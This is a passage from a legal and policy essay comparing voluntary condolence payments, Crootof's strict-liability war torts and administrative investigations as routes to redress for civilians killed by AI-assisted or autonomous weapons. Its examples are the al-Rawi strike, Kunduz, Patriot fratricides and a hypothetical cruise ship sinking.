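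One of the strikes hit a parked car in western Iraq. Al-Rawi, aged 20, was standing a few metres away, according to his brother Anmar. Anmar told Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm from air attacks, that he had to identify his brother's remains. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, links the death to the one civilian killing the Pentagon acknowledged from that night.

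The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) describes al-Rawi's killing as the death of one man in an airstrike at Al Qaim. Officials had expressed condolences to the family and were still considering a payment. In a letter to the family dated 29 January 2025, the Air Force chief of staff offered sympathy but did not explain the strike or say how anyone would be held accountable for it.

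In March 2026, more than two years after the death, Anmar told Airwars that the family had received no money from the US military. The Iraqi Red Crescent had offered 250,000 dinars, about £141, towards repairing its house. "There has to be some sort of recognition and apology," Anmar said. Central Command declined to comment on payment, and the Department of War's next annual report does not mention the case.

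A military spokesperson first told Airwars that an internal investigation had found "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting process, then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described. These answers conflict unless the investigators never checked whether AI was used, in which case the first would not be evidence that AI wasn't used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and reports that none so far has examined the technology used to select a target.

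Moore's statement shows that the military used computer vision around the time of the strikes, but not that the software found this car. Even if it did, the software may have made no mistake. Al-Rawi was standing near the target, so he could have died even if the strike hit the car the officers meant to hit. To blame an AI system, a court would need to know whether the software proposed the car, whether the proposal was wrong, and whether the officers checked who was nearby.

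None of these questions affects whether the family could receive a payment under Section 1213, because the department had already accepted that a US strike more likely than not killed a civilian. The main advantage of tying payment to harm is that a family does not have to obtain classified records or understand a computer model, and an armed force can pay without waiting for engineers to agree on what went wrong.

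### Finding the harm and being willing to pay

A payment rule based on harm still requires someone to establish that the harm occurred. After a US airstrike near El Burr in Somalia on 1 April 2018, the military acknowledged the deaths of a woman and a child. It did not accept that the strike had also killed a teenage boy until civil society groups supplied new information. The Department of War reported his death to Congress in 2026, so for eight years the official figures gave no basis for offering his family anything.

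Officials must also want to pay. In November 2024, CIVIC and other groups asked the Secretary of Defense to make payments at least where the department had already confirmed the harm and the victims had asked for payment and could be reached (CIVIC, 2024). In those cases, the only apparent obstacle left was the department's own decision.

A military's willingness to pay does not always lead to payment. After a US strike near Al Hillah in Iraq in December 2023 killed two men and injured a third, the military asked a nongovernmental organisation to help it contact the families and offer money. Each family replied that it wanted no further contact, according to the Department of Defense.

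The February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has also raised questions about AI. US forces used AI tools in their Iran campaign, according to Airwars, but nobody has shown that AI caused the Minab strike. As in al-Rawi's case, a payment would require only a finding that US forces or their partners had caused the harm. A commander could still refuse, and the interim regulations might forbid payment if officials treated the local population as at war with the United States.

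AI's role in a strike is still worth investigating even though payment does not depend on it, because paying families does not correct faulty software. Keeping a record of that role seems feasible, since the US agency that runs Project Maven already attaches a standard notice to intelligence products generated by AI. A similar entry in each strike's file would have let Central Command answer Airwars' question.

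Investigators would need time to use such records. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on cuts to the staff who deal with civilian harm. Central Command was still assessing reports of 15 other incidents in Yemen, and the families involved could not expect an offer until those assessments were complete.

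## Proposals for redress: voluntary payments or legal liability

The families of the people killed in the Yemen strikes had no right to a payment, so they could not compel the US military to make one when it decided not to. Some lawyers would give such families a legal claim against the state, while others would keep payments voluntary but improve what comes with them.

Anyone arguing for voluntary payment after an autonomous weapon harm has to draw on wider work on condolence payments. The best-known proposals for autonomous weapons rely on legal liability, investigations inside the armed forces, or a ban. CIVIC's recommendations on amends cover civilian harm from any weapon, so they are not a position on autonomous weapons in particular.

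### The case for paying voluntarily

A commander can offer money without establishing who was to blame. US Senator Charles Robb made a similar argument in 1999, after a US training flight in Italy had cut a cable-car line and killed twenty people. In a letter that Crootof quotes, Robb wrote that it might never be clear whose act caused the accident, but that "ultimate responsibility lies with the United States", which should therefore compensate the families.

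Voluntary payment can also be quick. The Pentagon's regulations aim for an offer within 90 days, although al-Rawi's family was still waiting after two years. The money comes from the state that chose to use the weapon. Governments may accept voluntary payment more readily than a legal duty, since states are reluctant to admit legal liability for damage in war, according to *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability*.

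The weakness of voluntary funding is that it raises little money. Luke Moffett, a law professor at Queen's University Belfast, gives the example of the International Criminal Court's trust fund for victims, which depends on voluntary contributions and receives €2 million to €5 million a year (Articles of War, *Beyond Compliance Symposium*, 2024). In one case, against the Ugandan rebel commander Dominic Ongwen, the court recognised nearly 50,000 victims and set symbolic compensation at €750 each. The total is about €37 million, or seven to nineteen years of contributions.

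### What should come with the money

Wexler and Robbennolt would keep amends for lawful casualties separate from legal liability, but they think money alone is not enough. They propose combining payment with acknowledgement, explanation, respect for local culture and ritual, and steps to prevent similar harm. They want armed forces to make amends systematically and report on them. They also ask who has the standing to offer or accept an apology.

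Deciding who should apologize is harder with an autonomous weapon. Wexler and Robbennolt intend amends to help the people who caused a death as well as the bereaved, because soldiers can suffer moral injury from killing a civilian even when the law allowed it. If the last human decision was to send a weapon to a stretch of sea, perhaps no soldier will feel responsible for the particular deaths. The families might find an apology from the officer who launched it irrelevant, and one from a head of government might mean more to them.

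The evidence for the design comes from US military practice and from empirical research on apology and amends. Officials often assumed that a simple payment programme recognises victims' dignity, wins over the population and benefits the troops, but Wexler and Robbennolt acknowledge that nobody had systematically evaluated this assumption by 2017. Silverman's later study of Iraq linked payments to lower violence, a finding that bears mainly on whether they win over the population.

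Wexler and Robbennolt concentrate on lawful harm because a criminal trial can already provide some amends after an unlawful killing. A trial should explain how the victim died, and a sentence acknowledges the victim's worth. They concede that in practice the family may take part only as witnesses. After the cruise ship sinks, there would be no trial, even if the sinking broke the law. The families would need to get an explanation and an acknowledgement some other way, so the design suits their case even though Wexler and Robbennolt wrote it for lawful harm.

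In July 2016, President Obama issued an executive order committing the US government to acknowledge its responsibility for civilian casualties and offer condolences, including ex gratia payments. The order set policy but gave families no legal claim.

### Crootof's war torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim damages. In 2016 Crootof proposed the name "war tort" for a serious violation of international humanitarian law that gives rise to state responsibility. One attack could be both a war tort and a war crime. She thinks a separate name matters because people now call almost any terrible event in war a war crime, which implies that a person must be guilty and draws attention away from the state.

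Crootof believes autonomous weapons are too useful to outlaw and may even prove more humane than soldiers. She therefore chooses tort law, which would let states use the weapons but require payment for accidents, over criminal law, which tries to stop an activity altogether. She would make the state liable rather than the officer because the state can change the weapon's design, decides how often to use it, and has enough money to compensate everyone.

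Liability would be strict, so a state would pay for harm its weapon caused even if it had taken reasonable care. Under a negligence rule, the cruise ship families would have to show that somebody had programmed, tested or deployed the weapon carelessly. Crootof thinks proving this would be nearly impossible with such complex systems. A state could also escape a negligence claim by taking the usual precautions, even if it had no good reason to use the weapon at all. Strict liability would give it a reason to use the weapon less often, to use it more carefully, and to protect it against hacking. The state would have a defence only if it could prove that a victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

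This rule is difficult to combine with the 2016 definition of a war tort as a violation of humanitarian law. Under strict liability, the families would not have to prove carelessness, but the state could still deny having committed a violation. Crootof's 2022 article largely removes this problem, because states would have to pay for lawful harm too. The families of the fishing crew who died beside the warship could then claim as well.

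Some lawyers object to this extension. Abraham, in *Frameworks for Accountability*, argues that a state should owe reparations only when it has violated the law of war, and that only other states should have the right to claim them. On this view, Crootof blurs the difference between harm the law permits and wrongs it forbids. Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate?*, expects liability for incidental injuries to disrupt the existing balance of powers and interests in the law of war.

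Abraham's distinction matters more for deciding whom to blame than for deciding who should bear the cost. Domestic law already imposes strict liability for some lawful activities, such as keeping a dangerous animal, without implying that the activity is wrong. A defender of Abraham's position would have to explain why war should be different. One possible reason is that, under strict liability, a state fighting a lawful defensive war would owe money to civilians on the side that attacked it.

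### Whether states would agree

Crootof sees the history of voluntary payments as a hopeful sign. The United States offered to compensate the families of the Flight 655 victims shortly after the shootdown, but it would not accept fault while others were calling the attack a massacre. She infers that governments resist moral blame more than paying, and might welcome a way to accept liability without guilt. Many governments have already accepted a similar arrangement for their forces abroad. NATO's Status of Forces Agreement lets injured citizens of a host country seek civil damages for wrongful acts by visiting troops.

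The same history can also suggest that governments are unlikely to accept legal liability. A government that can pay small sums when it chooses, and refuse without giving reasons, has little to gain by accepting a legal debt with no fixed limit. The NATO agreement is between allies, whereas war torts claims would often come from an enemy's citizens.

Crootof acknowledges that states avoid committing to legal liability. They have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few have come into force. She argues that autonomous weapons are different because a massacre without a culprit would cause enough outcry to expand criminal law, and states would rather pay than let that happen. Flight 655 is evidence against this prediction, because the outcry over it led to no public punishments.

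### Where the families could claim

Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, makes two main objections to the 2016 war tort proposal. The first is that states are already responsible for their violations of humanitarian law, so it is unclear what a war tort adds. The second is that few international courts could hear the claims. Only states can bring cases to the International Court of Justice, and they are often reluctant to do so.

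Domestic courts are not much more promising. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, explains that relatives of Flight 655's passengers could not sue the United States, which keeps its immunity for combat activities, or the manufacturer of the air defence weapon, which was also immune. The families from the cruise ship would probably face the same obstacles in an American court.

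Crootof had anticipated part of the second objection. In 2016 only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and China, France, Russia and the United States did not. She therefore suggested a special tribunal for autonomous weapons, where independent officials called International Representative Plaintiffs could sue states on behalf of victims. A country could also open its own courts to such claims, but she preferred an international arrangement because of the political problems of suing foreign states.

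Crootof's later paper, *Implementing War Torts* (2023), answers the first objection better than the second, because compensation for lawful harm would clearly add to existing law. It compares international tribunals, claims commissions, victims' funds, domestic courts and hybrids of these as possible forums. It also considers who could claim, what harm and causation they would have to prove, and what defences a state would have. Crootof observes that states now regularly create special bodies for mass claims, such as the proposed claims commission for Ukraine, but that each helps only a specific and politically popular group.

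A permanent body would be fairer, and the Ukraine example makes it seem more realistic than it did in 2018, but the states that field autonomous weapons would still have to consent to it. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Hathaway and Squires, 2026) points out that civilians often receive no compensation even when a state has acted unlawfully and therefore owes it. A new legal duty would not help much if states ignored it too.

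Governments can also bargain away their citizens' claims. In 2012 the International Court of Justice noted that almost every peace settlement of the previous century had either waived reparations or used lump sums and set-offs. The court found it hard to see a binding rule that each victim must receive full compensation.

Participants in the UN talks on autonomous weapons have reaffirmed that a state remains responsible for the AI it deploys in armed conflict. Under that principle, the cruise ship families would know which state to blame, but not where to file a claim or how much to expect.

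### Dickinson's alternative

Dickinson thinks lawyers have overlooked what she calls administrative accountability, by which she means the investigations, discipline and reforms that governments can carry out without a criminal trial or a lawsuit. Her main example is the US attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz. Investigators found that the gunship had taken off early, before its crew received the list of sites they must not attack. The gunship's video feed then failed. Senior officials had the list but approved the target without noticing that the coordinates matched the hospital's.

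The investigators concluded that some personnel had violated the law of war but had not committed war crimes. The military imposed penalties ranging from counselling to removal from command, and the Secretary of Defense ordered reviews of training, command systems and the rules for using force. The process could therefore deal with a series of mistakes that together led to an unintended attack on a hospital.

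Dickinson's other example directly involves automation. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence system misidentified a British aircraft as a missile. The operator accepted the identification, and the battery shot down the aircraft, killing its crew. In a second incident, operators readied the system in response to a false missile track. It was set to fire automatically and shot down an American F-18. A task force of mostly civilian experts studied the failures, and Dickinson credits its report with significant reforms.

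These investigations led to corrections, whereas commanders in Iraq did not use records of condolence payments to correct their operations. When an autonomous weapon might repeat an error, finding the fault could save more lives than any payment. The Patriots, however, killed military aircrew from the United States and its closest ally. A government has strong reasons to investigate those deaths, but foreign civilians cannot count on the same effort.

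Dickinson acknowledges that officials have wide discretion over whether to investigate and what penalties to impose, that they may lack independence, and that much of the process can remain secret. She cites the military law expert Eugene Fidell, who argued that the Pentagon should have held a court of inquiry into Kunduz and closed it to the public only while examining classified evidence. She also suggests a Pentagon directive on accountability for autonomous systems, and proposes using the UN talks, which were partially deadlocked by 2018, to work on better administrative procedures.

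Secrecy is a problem for legal liability too. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that the law of state responsibility does not oblige a government to tell its own legislature or public who authorised an attack. A state could compensate the cruise ship passengers' governments and still keep that information secret at home.

### Whether money can bring accountability

Human Rights Watch considers a scheme under which a government would compensate anyone harmed by its autonomous weapons without proof of fault, like existing schemes for vaccine injuries. It doubts that many governments would agree. It also argues that societies adopt such schemes for products that are worth their risks, and it does not accept that autonomous weapons are. It mainly objects that compensation differs from accountability, which should also deter, assign moral blame and recognise the victim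 as someone wronged. It therefore calls for a ban on the weapons.

The scheme Human Rights Watch rejects would at least create a duty to pay, so most of its objections apply more strongly to condolence payments. Human Rights Watch and Crootof disagree about deterrence, though, and that depends on the amount paid. If a thousand people died on the cruise ship and the United States paid each family the Iran Air average of about $249,200, the bill would be about $249 million, or 83 times the $3 million annual limit on ex gratia payments. A defence ministry would notice a bill of that size but would hardly notice one at the current limit.

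The point about blame is harder to answer, because paying money does not condemn anyone. But if Crootof is right that nobody acted recklessly, no individual deserves to be convicted for the sinking. The families could still reasonably demand that the state admit it wronged them. A tribunal hearing a war torts case could find that the state had wronged them. A condolence payment could come with an apology, but not with an admission of wrongdoing.

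Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, would rather find a way to hold individuals criminally responsible than impose strict liability. Writing about AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, they want judges to recognise "digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators" so that the rules on commanders and accomplices could close the accountability gap. Crootof objected that earlier proposals to adapt command responsibility would turn negligence into a war crime, and Scharf and Bazzy's proposal would have to avoid the same result.

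Human rights law provides a separate argument against leaving payment voluntary. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires an effective remedy for anyone whose rights have been violated, and for serious violations this includes investigation and, where the evidence supports it, prosecution. Moffett argues in Articles of War that ex gratia payments must comply with human rights law, and notes that armed forces have used compensation to avoid legal scrutiny. If the sinking of the cruise ship violated the passengers' right to life, the state could not meet its duty by paying each family $5,000 without investigating the sinking.

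But this argument works only if there was a violation. Whether a killing in war violates the right to life depends mainly on humanitarian law, so the family of someone who dies in a lawful attack will usually have no right to a remedy. Moffett gives the example of two boys walking along a road. An army jeep swerves to avoid a suspected bomb and kills one boy, then sets off another device, which kills the second. Under a strict reading of the current rules, neither family would qualify for reparations.

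Moffett would therefore base reparations on harm related to the conflict, as Britain, Germany, Japan and Iraq have done in programmes for civilians affected by war. Officials would still have to report credible evidence of a violation, so that a payment could not be used to conceal a crime. He accepts that there would not be enough money if everyone harmed by a war could claim. A programme limited to autonomous weapons would cost less, but it would favour some families over others because of the kind of weapon that killed their relatives.

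### The cruise ship under each arrangement

Dickinson borrows six questions from the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw that any account of accountability should answer. The table applies them to the cruise ship, assuming the weapon was American. The right-hand column combines the strict liability and special tribunal that Crootof proposed in her 2016 article with her later extension of the proposal to lawful harm.

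| Mashaw's question | Voluntary payment under current US rules | War torts claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who answers? | Nobody has to; a commander may offer money | The state that fielded the weapon |
| To whom? | Superiors in the military, and Congress through reports | The families, or an official who sues for them |
| For what? | Deaths and injuries from the use of force | The same harm, whether or not the attack was lawful |
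| By what process? | An internal assessment and a commander's decision | A case before an independent tribunal |
| By what standard? | The commander's judgement, including the likely effect on local relations | Strict liability, with a defence if the victim took an unreasonable risk |
| With what effect? | Usually up to $5,000 for each person, without admission of fault | Compensation that the state owes, and a finding that it is responsible |

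The families would do better under legal liability on almost every row of the table, but no tribunal exists to impose it. A commander could offer a payment under the existing rules. The two approaches could also be combined, with a state paying each family within weeks without asking it to give up its claim, and a tribunal deducting that sum from any later award. Moffett suggests that early help, such as specialist rehabilitation, may ease the immediate effects of an injury and reduce the cost of reparations later.

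Even then, the families might not learn why the weapon mistook a cruise ship for a warship. Strict liability makes the cause of the error legally irrelevant, so a tribunal could order full compensation without examining the software. The state would still need to investigate in the way Dickinson describes, and publish enough of the investigation for the families to understand what happened.
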